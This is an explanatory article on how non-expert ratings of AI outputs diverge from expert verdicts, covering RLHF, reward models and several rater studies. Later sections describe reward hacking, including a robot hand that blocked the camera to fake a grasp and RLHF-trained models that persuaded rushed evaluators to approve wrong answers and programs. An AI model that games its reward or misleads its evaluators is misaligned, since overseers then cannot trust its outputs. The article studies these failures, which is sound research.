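# The gap between non-expert ratings and expert verdicts on AI outputs

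## What raters, experts and training rewards each measure

The rater–expert gap is the difference between the ratings non-experts give an AI model's outputs and the verdicts experts or exact checks give the same outputs. Here, a non-expert rater is anyone who judges an output without the knowledge, time or tools to check it fully. Who counts as one depends on the task. A professional programmer is a non-expert rater when given ten minutes to judge a program that needs an hour of testing. An expert verdict comes from someone qualified in the subject who has enough time to check. Many studies instead use a gold label, which is the answer the study treats as correct because untimed experts, a set of tests or a formal check support it.

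Developers use ratings to train AI models, and public leaderboards use ratings to rank them. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), for instance, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Random mistakes in such votes do limited harm because they tend to cancel out as votes accumulate, but mistakes that lean in one direction remain however many people vote. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training on their ratings rewards confidence, and the model's ratings may rise without its answers improving.

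### From judgments to a training reward

The best-known method of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions, generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and asks people which they prefer. Some developers collect scores on a scale, but most train on comparisons. Lambert estimates that one human judgment costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, which makes it too expensive to ask people about every answer the model produces in later training.

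Developers therefore build a reward model, which predicts the raters' judgments. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P over the choices raters made.

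Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting point, so that training raises

average score − λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A smaller λ or a longer run means more optimisation pressure, that is, a stronger push of outputs towards a high reward. A developer can apply the same kind of pressure without any training, by drawing a hundred answers and keeping the one with the top score.

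This procedure does not mark any answer as correct. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave every probability unchanged. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is often just the better of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters always see that answers of type A are worth 1. They recognise answers of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and overlook their value in the other 60%. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it the higher score, by about 0.4 points. Yet even counting only the value raters recognise, type B answers are worth 4 on average, compared with 1 for type A.

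RLHF is now only one part of the training that turns a raw language model into a product. AI models supply much of the preference data, and developers also train on automatic checks such as unit tests or known final answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats these substitutes as imperfect too, because an AI judge passes on its own approximation of human values, and a check of the final answer does not cover the reasoning behind it. Human rating errors differ in that the people who might notice them are also the people who make them.

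### True quality, human rating and learned reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment comparing models before and after training. It distinguishes three quantities. True quality, R*, is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. The human rating, R^human, is how people with limited time judge the output. The learned reward, R^train, is an automatic stand-in for the human rating and the only one of the three that training raises directly.

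A human rating differs from true quality whenever a rater approves a wrong output or rejects a right one. Casper and colleagues describe a case where developers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, where it looked like a grasp. The raters had enough knowledge and time to judge the grasp but lacked a tool such as a second camera angle, which would probably have exposed the mistake.

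The learned reward can diverge from the ratings even if every rating is right. Many scoring rules fit the same finite set of comparisons, as Casper and colleagues point out, and a reward model may learn to reward a feature that merely accompanied good answers in the data. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare words or word fragments because a quirk of the reward model gives such output a high score.

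When training exploits a quirk that only the reward model has, R^train rises while R^human falls, and a developer who reads a few outputs will see the problem. When training exploits a weakness that the reward model learned from the raters, R^train and R^human can both rise while R* stays the same. Reading a few outputs may not reveal this problem, because the developer may share the raters' weakness. Wen and colleagues argue that most earlier work on reward hacking (raising the reward without achieving the goal) dealt with failures that people could easily spot.

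The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against evaluating a system with only the reward model used in training, and recommends, among other things, fresh human preferences or factual checks. Fresh preferences will expose a quirk of the reward model, but the developer needs factual checks to catch errors that the new raters share with the old ones.

### Lack of knowledge, lack of time, and different aims

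A rater may be a non-expert because they don't know the subject or because they have too little time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) used one task for each case. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, requires specialist knowledge that most participants lack. QuALITY consists of questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer them after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, but a time limit makes that reader a non-expert.

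Casper and colleagues class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable within RLHF, because a developer can pay for more time and care. They class the inability to judge hard tasks as fundamental, because it can persist even when raters have full information and no time limit. In one study they cite, people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

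The third reason is that a rater and an expert may want different things from an answer. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, observes that expert users favour technical depth and precise terms, while novices favour accessibility and links to familiar ideas. A novice who prefers the plainer of two correct explanations has made no mistake, even if a physicist would choose the other.

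Differences of taste are common in the data that developers train on. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Reward models tended to predict a clear winner even where the raters had split, so training on such a reward favours one taste as if everyone shared it.

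Zhang and colleagues counted disagreements among raters, so their figures don't show that most of the rater–expert gap is taste. A flaw that every rater overlooks produces no disagreement, yet it is just the kind an expert would find. The figures do show that asking raters which answer they prefer will mix taste with error. Researchers can largely avoid this by asking whether an answer is correct, on questions with a gold label. On other questions, experts may also differ among themselves. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) found that experts applied different but reasonable standards to business proposals.

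### Measures of the gap

Six measures recur in the literature. The first four follow Wen and colleagues.

- Correctness is the share of outputs that are right according to the gold label.
- The approval rate is the share of outputs that raters judge correct or acceptable.
- The evaluation error rate is the share of outputs on which the rater and the gold label disagree, in either direction.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct.
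- Agreement on pairs is the share of pairs in which the rater, or the reward model, prefers the output that the expert verdict or gold label places higher.
- The difference in model ranking is the extent to which ratings put whole models in another order than expert verdicts do.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions. Model A is the starting point, and B and C are versions of A that were trained further, each in a different way.

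| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 45 | 45 | 63 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 20 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 12 of 30 |
| Approval rate | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% | 40% |
| Evaluation error rate | 25% | 37% | 19% |

Both kinds of training raised approval, B's slightly more than C's. B gives no more correct answers than A, and all twelve of its extra approvals went to wrong answers. C gives twenty more correct answers than A, and raters are no more likely to accept its wrong answers than A's. The difference is large for someone who acts only on approved answers, since 84% of C's approved answers are correct, compared with 69% of A's and 58% of B's.

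Approval exceeds correctness by 15 points for A, 27 for B and 5 for C. This gap can hide many errors, because wrongly rejected answers offset wrongly approved ones. If raters approve 20 wrong answers and reject 20 right ones out of 100, the gap is zero but the evaluation error rate is 40%. For this reason, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a study of automatic scoring rules, reports both the average size of the error and its average direction. It calls a rule "optimistic" when the rule scores outputs above their true reward.

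The false positive rate can rise even when no wrong answer has become more convincing. For example, 20 of A's 50 wrong answers might be easy to see through, so that raters approve only 2 of them, while the other 30 are hard to see through and raters approve 18. The overall rate is 40%. If a new model corrects the 20 easy cases and leaves the rest unchanged, its false positive rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that both the earlier and the later model got wrong.

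Reward models are usually judged by agreement on pairs of outputs. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) define this as ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which the reward model scores the better output above every worse one. They note that developers like this measure because it needs only human preference labels. But when those labels come from non-experts, a high ranking accuracy shows only that R^train matches R^human, not that it matches R*. Agreement between people has a similar limit, because raters who all miss the same flaw would agree 100% of the time. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among raters, and between raters and researchers, in three well-known RLHF projects.

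Agreement on pairs also doesn't determine how models will rank. Suppose the gold label favors C's answer over B's in 60 of 100 pairs and B's in the other 40, and raters agree with the gold label on 80 of the 100. If they make mistakes at the same rate in both groups, C still wins 56 pairs. If all 20 mistakes are on pairs that C should have won, C wins only 40 and ranks below B.

### A gap at one moment and a gap that grows

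Model A's raters approve 40% of its wrong answers. This single measurement doesn't show whether training on their ratings will lead to C, where approval ends up closer to correctness, or to B, where it ends up further away. Finding out requires measuring the gap before and after training, on the same questions, with raters who have the same knowledge, time and tools.

A growing gap between reward and actual quality is called over-optimisation. Lambert describes its typical course: the reward keeps climbing while quality rises, then declines. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tracked this pattern in a setting where an exact check supplies the true reward throughout. One of its scoring rules could not detect padding in explanations and, before training, scored the worse text higher in about 21% of test pairs. During training on that rule, the reported reward came close to perfect while the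 true reward fell behind it. A different imperfect reward, which the paper calls the judge, stayed level with a control run that used the exact check, so an error in the reward does not always produce a growing gap.

A partial explanation from Shang and colleagues is that the effect of an error depends on which outputs the model already produces. A wrong score for an answer that the model almost never gives barely affects training. An unduly low score for a common but mediocre answer can even help, because training might otherwise settle on that answer for a long time. Only some errors do harm, typically high scores for bad answers that the model is likely to give. Shang and colleagues proved their results for a simplified model with a single prompt, and also tested the idea on real language models. Versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by their expected harm usually predicted performance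 after RLHF better than the unweighted version did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

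## Lay and expert ratings of the same outputs

The most direct way to measure the gap between non-experts and experts is to have both groups rate the same texts. These studies differ in who counts as an expert, how long people spend on each text, and whether both groups answer the same question about it. What a difference in ratings means often depends on these details.

### Crowd workers and planted errors

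*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) is an early example. The researchers took 40 general questions that need no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had OpenAI's model GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. Some answers were correct. Others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, and others had sound content but a language learner's spelling or grammar. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long. The researchers checked each one by hand and edited those that lacked the intended errors. The major errors were fairly obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

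Two groups compared the versions in pairs, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. In the first group, 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made 5,280 comparisons. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each choice. The second group, 20 people, judged 200 of the same comparisons and took about two minutes over each. Wu and Aji call this group experts, but its members needed only a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not training in the subject of the question. The crowd workers also knew enough to judge these questions. They probably lacked the time or incentive to read carefully, so the study compares hasty readers with more careful ones.

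The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Every version starts with 1,000 points. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected scores, so an upset moves the ratings more than a predictable win. The expected-score formula gives the same curve as Bradley–Terry on a different scale. Equal ratings mean an expected score of 50%, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%.

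On accuracy alone, the crowd gave the short correct answers 963 points and the short answers with major errors 955. That eight-point lead means an expected score of 51% for the correct answers, barely better than chance. The careful group gave the same two versions 1,040 and 787 points, an expected score of 81% for the correct one.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Careful group |
|---|---|---|
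| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, about 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Among the crowd, doubling the length raised an answer's score by 88 points when it had major errors and by 121 when it was correct. Removing the major errors added only 33 points to a short answer and 66 to a long one. The careful group valued length about as much as the crowd did (60 and 133 points), but removing the errors added 197 and 270 points. Both groups therefore preferred longer answers, but they differed in how much they noticed or minded the errors.

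Some of the crowd's result is probably noise. Workers who choose at random or call many ties pull all ratings towards 1,000. But random choices would shrink the effects of both length and errors, and could not make length count for more than correctness. The crowd preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one, and more votes of the same kind would not have reversed that preference.

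### The reasons raters give

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) defined an expert as someone with at least a bachelor's degree in a field and experience working in it. The researchers hired 13 experts across biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. The experts compared pairs of paragraph-length answers to questions from Reddit and justified each choice in writing. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and made 260 judgments on 140 pairs.

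In 65 of these pairs, people had written both answers, and one answer had more Reddit upvotes than the other. Upvotes are a rough lay rating because the voters' expertise is unknown. The experts preferred the more popular answer 62% of the time on average. This ranged from 40% in computing to 80% in history, but most fields had only ten such pairs, so the differences between fields mean little.

To find out why the groups choose differently, Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' justifications with 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that searched the web for its answers. The crowd workers lacked subject knowledge but could consult documents the model had retrieved. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 justifications and crowd workers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor for experts 12 times and for crowd workers 6 times. Crowd workers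 more often based their choice on how concise or specific an answer was. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

These counts are weaker evidence than they may seem. The two groups judged answers to different questions, from different models. The experts also had to justify every choice, while the crowd workers did not, and the experts' texts were about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy. The explanation is still plausible, because a reader who does not know the causes of baldness can see that an answer is clear but not that it leaves out genetics. An expert in the study pointed out that both answers to the question about baldness left it out.

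Xu and colleagues' crowd workers tended to prefer short, direct answers, whereas Wu and Aji's preferred long ones, so non-expert raters do not always favor length. Both groups relied on features they could judge without checking the facts, but the feature that mattered most varied with the task.

### Physicians and laypeople

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' and laypeople's ratings of the same medical answers. The study used 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions, with one answer to each post from each of three 2025 models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten laypeople with no medical knowledge rated all 90 answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The average ratings were as follows.

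| Quality rated | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm, lower is better (physicians) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Actionability (laypeople) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

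The physicians' ratings clearly separated ChatGPT-5 from the other two models. The laypeople's ratings of trustworthiness barely differed between models, with 0.15 points between the top and bottom, compared with 0.54 for the physicians' ratings of accuracy. Only the trust ratings fit Afolabi and colleagues' description of the lay ratings in general as showing little separation. The laypeople ranked the models in the same order as the physicians on actionability, meaning whether the advice gives clear steps to take, with 0.71 points between the top and bottom. They reversed that order on ease of understanding.

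The two questionnaires had no quality in common, so the table does not strictly show a gap between raters and experts. The instructions defined trustworthiness for the laypeople as whether an answer sounds reliable and believable, so they could answer correctly and still give a false statement a high score. The ratings suggest that asking laypeople about trust would tell a developer little about medical accuracy, but that asking about clear next steps would have identified the model physicians preferred, at least among these three.

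A sample of ten laypeople can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Their average age was about 25, nine of the ten lived in Europe, and all had at least begun a university degree. The study's reported margins of error, about a tenth of a point either way, are roughly what 300 independent ratings per model would give. But the same ten people supplied all 300, and another ten might have rated differently. The correlations between the groups are even less precise. For ChatGPT-5, lay trust and physician-rated accuracy correlated at 0.03 over 30 answers, but a sample that small is compatible with anything from about −0.33 to 0.39. For Gemini, the same correlation was 0.47. Eight of the 45 correlations in the analysis looked significant, whereas chance alone would produce about two.

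The study also included few bad answers. The physicians flagged an invented fact only once in 450 ratings, so the laypeople had almost no opportunity to trust a fabricated claim, and the study cannot establish a false positive rate.

### High ratings from experts

Experts can also prefer AI answers, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean the rater was fooled. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools compared answers to 40 questions that first-year students might ask about contract law. The professors wrote some of the answers. The others came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course's textbook. Across 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, and none of them judged their own answers.

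The sixteen professors who judged the answers preferred the AI's to a fellow professor's in about 75% of comparisons. Each of them chose the AI answer more often than not, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning. The AI's advantage was about the same whether the question involved recalling a case, explaining a doctrine, analysing a hypothetical dispute or discussing policy.

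Style might also sway experts. Salinas and colleagues tested this by predicting each choice from surface features such as length, structure, readability and confidence of tone. Longer answers won more often, but the AI answers won more than their surface features predicted. This makes it harder to attribute the result to style alone, though it doesn't prove that the AI answers had better legal content, since the measurements may have missed other aspects of style.

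The law professors were asked for concise answers that would take no more than three minutes to write, and were discouraged from doing research, so their answers were not the best they could produce. The comparison is fair for a student deciding whom to ask after class, but it is weak evidence of how AI compares with a professor's considered opinion. The judges also gave an overall preference instead of checking each answer against the law, so a mistake that sounded right to most of them could have gone unnoticed.

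For *EuroExec*, a benchmark of business decisions, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 professionals write 413 detailed questions drawn from cases they had worked on. For 33 of these, the professional who wrote the question also wrote an ideal answer. Two other experts then ranked it blind against answers from six AI models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The human answer came first 74% of the time.

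This setup favoured the humans. Each question had to be rewritten until an AI model's answers met no more than 60% of a checklist, which took around 30 attempts on average, so the collection leaves out questions that AI handles well. The person who wrote the ideal answer had also written the checklist. Arnal and colleagues work for Sovrano AI, the company that built the benchmark. Together with the law study, their result shows that whether experts prefer AI or human answers depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with and under which conditions. Neither result includes lay raters, but if laypeople had preferred the AI answers to the contract-law questions, they would have agreed with the professors.

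Experts showed some preference for AI answers even in 2023. When Xu and colleagues had experts compare human answers with those of GPT-3, a much weaker model, the experts chose GPT-3's answer 62% of the time on average. They chose it in 90% of cases in economics and law but in only 24% in history, where the human answers were by far the longest and most complex.

### How far experts agree with each other

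An expert's verdict is a useful standard only if another expert would give a similar one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between experts across a wide range of work. The benchmark was built at OpenAI and consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast. Graders from the relevant occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. They rated the best model's work (Claude Opus 4.1) as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

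Two such graders agreed 71% of the time, with half credit given when only one of them called a tie. Two people choosing a winner by coin toss would score 50%. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in well-known RLHF projects, so agreement this high doesn't by itself show that the raters are experts. The graders agreed most on the weaker models, whose work they could more easily tell from a professional's, so expert grading may become less precise as models improve.

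The EuroExec evaluators spent about five hours on each question but agreed only modestly. Arnal and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.34 between two experts' rankings of the same answers. Tau is the share of pairs that both people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means that the two experts put 67% of pairs in the same order. But when results were averaged over all questions, the ten strictest evaluators ranked the six models in nearly the same order as the ten most lenient, which suggests that much of the disagreement over single answers evened out.

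The law professors agreed on about 65% of the pairs for doctrine and hypothetical disputes, 68% for cases and statutes, and 77% for policy. Salinas and colleagues compare these figures with the lowest agreement that the AI's win rate would allow, and conclude that the professors share a professional standard. But chance alone would produce more agreement than that minimum. Two professors who each picked the AI answer 75% of the time, regardless of what it said, would agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). Only the figure for policy is clearly higher than that.

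Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement. On EuroExec, tau rose from 0.34 for overall preference to 0.43 when the ranking came from checklists. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the data company Surge AI, had software engineers judge single criteria, such as whether an AI agent had warned the user of a particular risk. Two engineers gave the same verdict on 85% of 293 criteria and preferred the same attempt in 14 of 15 pairs. The comparison covered only five tasks. Both engineers also saw the verdict of three AI graders before giving their own whenever the graders were unanimous, which probably raised the agreement between the engineers.

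Narrow criteria don't help when experts disagree about what the criteria should be. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed descriptions of eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

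The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. For a single psychiatrist, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality being rated. Researchers commonly regard values below 0.40 as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.56 at best. Values can be low partly because the responses were much alike, since small disagreements then account for most of the variation. But the psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where mistakes could be most dangerous, and least about those on attention deficit disorder.

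Much of the psychiatrists' disagreement followed a pattern. One of the eight qualities they rated was whether the response made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for this, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. According to interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, because the system cannot know how isolated a user is or what help is within reach. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

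Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists followed different clinical philosophies, one centred on avoiding harm, one on keeping the person engaged, and one on cultural context. An average of their scores would reflect a standard that none of them holds. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession, but their ratings do show that experts with shared training and careful instructions can still disagree, much as *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* found for business proposals.

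### Reading the rater–expert gap against the expert–expert gap

Suppose a study finds that non-expert raters agree with an expert on 65% of pairs. The 35% disagreement rate equals the non-experts' error rate only if the expert never makes a mistake.

A simple model shows the difference. Assume that one output in each pair really is better, that an expert picks it with probability *a* and another rater with probability *b*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

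agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If experts are right 82% of the time, two of them will agree on about 70% of pairs, close to what Patwardhan and colleagues report. Even a perfect rater would agree with such an expert on only 82% of pairs. A rater who agrees with the expert on 65% of pairs must be right about 73% of the time. That rater is wrong more often than the expert, on 27% of pairs compared with 18%, but the 35% disagreement rate overstates the rater's errors.

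Patwardhan and colleagues report a real case with nearly these numbers. Their automatic grader, an AI model that stands in for the human experts, agreed with the experts 66% of the time. They describe this as only 5 points below the agreement between experts. In the simple model, those 5 points correspond to about 8 points of correctness, because the experts' own errors make the difference between a better and a worse rater look smaller. A small gap in agreement can therefore correspond to a larger gap in correctness, and a fairly good rater can look bad because its agreement is low.

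Low reliability limits how strongly two sets of ratings can correlate. In classical test theory, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Afolabi and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.49 for the physician panel and 0.50 for the lay panel, so even if both panels had judged the same quality, their average ratings should have correlated at only about 0.5. The seemingly moderate correlation of 0.47 between lay trust and medical accuracy for Gemini's answers is close to that maximum. The correlation of 0.03 for ChatGPT-5 is well below it, though 30 answers are too few to establish how far below.

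These corrections assume that experts err independently. When experts share a mistake, their agreement overstates their reliability, and a non-expert who is right counts as mistaken. Some researchers therefore plant known errors in the outputs and check whether experts catch them.

A rater can also agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. Arnal and colleagues had an AI model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, rank the same answers, and its tau with individual experts was 0.47, versus 0.34 between two experts. In the simple model, this would mean that the AI judge is right more often than an expert. The researchers reject that interpretation because the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. A judge that always ranked the generally stronger model first would agree with many expert verdicts without evaluating the individual answers.

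Where experts differ on principle, there may be no single correct answer for *a* and *b* to refer to. A layperson who accepts an AI response that only suggests seeing a professional will agree with one of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists and disagree with another, so the size of the rater–expert gap depends on which expert the researchers hired. Reporting the gap for each expert separately would at least show this. If the lay ratings fall within the range of the experts' ratings, a developer has little reason to call them errors. They are more clearly errors if they differ from every expert's ratings in the same direction.

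Wu and Aji's study can't show how often members of the careful group agreed with each other, because only one of them rated each of the 200 shared comparisons. Agreement between that group and the crowd was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This alone is weak evidence about the crowd, since GPT-4 as a judge scored only 0.09 with the careful group even though it too penalised major errors heavily. The stronger evidence is that the researchers knew which answers contained errors. When a gold label like this exists, it can show which group is mistaken, so agreement between experts matters less.

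### What one round of ratings leaves open

None of these studies shows that training on human ratings caused the gap it measured. Wu and Aji told GPT-4 to write the errors, so the errors had not been selected through training for getting past crowd workers. Their result shows that training on crowd workers' votes could reward errors they miss, but not how often this happens, or whether a model would learn to make such errors before it learned to give better answers.

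Comparing finished products doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback either. The three models in the medical study differ in size, training text and usual style, as well as in how their developers used human feedback. Laypeople may have found all three about equally trustworthy because all three write fluently. Language models learn much of their fluency from books and web pages before anyone rates their answers, so a model with no RLHF might have earned similar trust.

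To attribute a gap to training, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it is trained on ratings. Even then, if two experts disagree on three pairs in ten, a shift of a few points between the versions could easily be noise unless the experiment covers many outputs or uses questions with a gold label.

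## Experiments that train a model and then test its evaluators

Wen and colleagues made such a before-and-after comparison in 2024, using about 150 hours of human evaluation, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They concluded that RLHF can make a model better at convincing people without making it correct more often. A reanalysis has since found serious faults in the question-answering part of the experiment, while the programming part has held up better.

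### Two tasks, two small models and three rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit supplied the gold label. In the programming task, the model had to write Python programs to solve algorithmic problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

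Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The researchers first trained Meta's Llama 2 to imitate 531 answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate about 2,100 correct programs. They then trained both further by reinforcement learning, using two different rewards for answering questions and one for writing programs.

The task-specific reward for the questions came from a reward model trained on about 8,500 judgments of answers with arguments. People made these judgments without a time limit in an earlier study of AI debate. The general reward came from a reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a common source of preference data.

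For the programs, the researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. To imitate this, the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

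### Competent evaluators with too little time

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. Wen and colleagues first hired 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs. After ten practice items, they dismissed those who made too many mistakes, agreed with the model blindly, wrote careless tests or appeared to use ChatGPT.

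Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could write tests and run the code. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, never judged the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. They stated their confidence that the output was correct in steps of 25%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

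These evaluators counted as non-experts mainly because they lacked time. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read less than a quarter of a typical passage in three minutes. Some programmers may also have lacked practice, since not all of them had tried competitive programming. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a developer rushes competent people. It is much weaker evidence about people who lack knowledge, such as laypeople judging medical advice, because more time might not help them.

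### Approval rose and correctness did not

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward and cites the result as an example of a "performance illusion".

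These totals also show where the extra approvals went. The approval rate and the evaluation error rate both include wrong outputs that raters approve. Adding the two and subtracting correctness leaves exactly twice the share of such outputs:

wrong outputs approved = (approval + error − correctness) / 2

With the general reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, which was nearly all of the extra approval. Nearly all of the extra approval of programs also went to wrong ones, if the programs' correctness stayed level. With the task-specific reward, again assuming level correctness, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5% after the model was trained this way, which is worse than tossing a coin, though it had not been far below 50% before.

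The false positive rates in each column are based on the roughly 100 questions that both versions of the model got wrong. If each question received one verdict per version, each rise has a margin of error of about 13 points. Rises of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain.

The error rate rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones do not explain the result either. It rose for 76% of evaluators with the general reward, 71% with the task-specific reward and 90% in programming. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the others), which had only ten evaluators.

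The evaluators who judged programs do not seem to have become careless when faced with more polished outputs. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. This check is less informative for the questions, because evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions.

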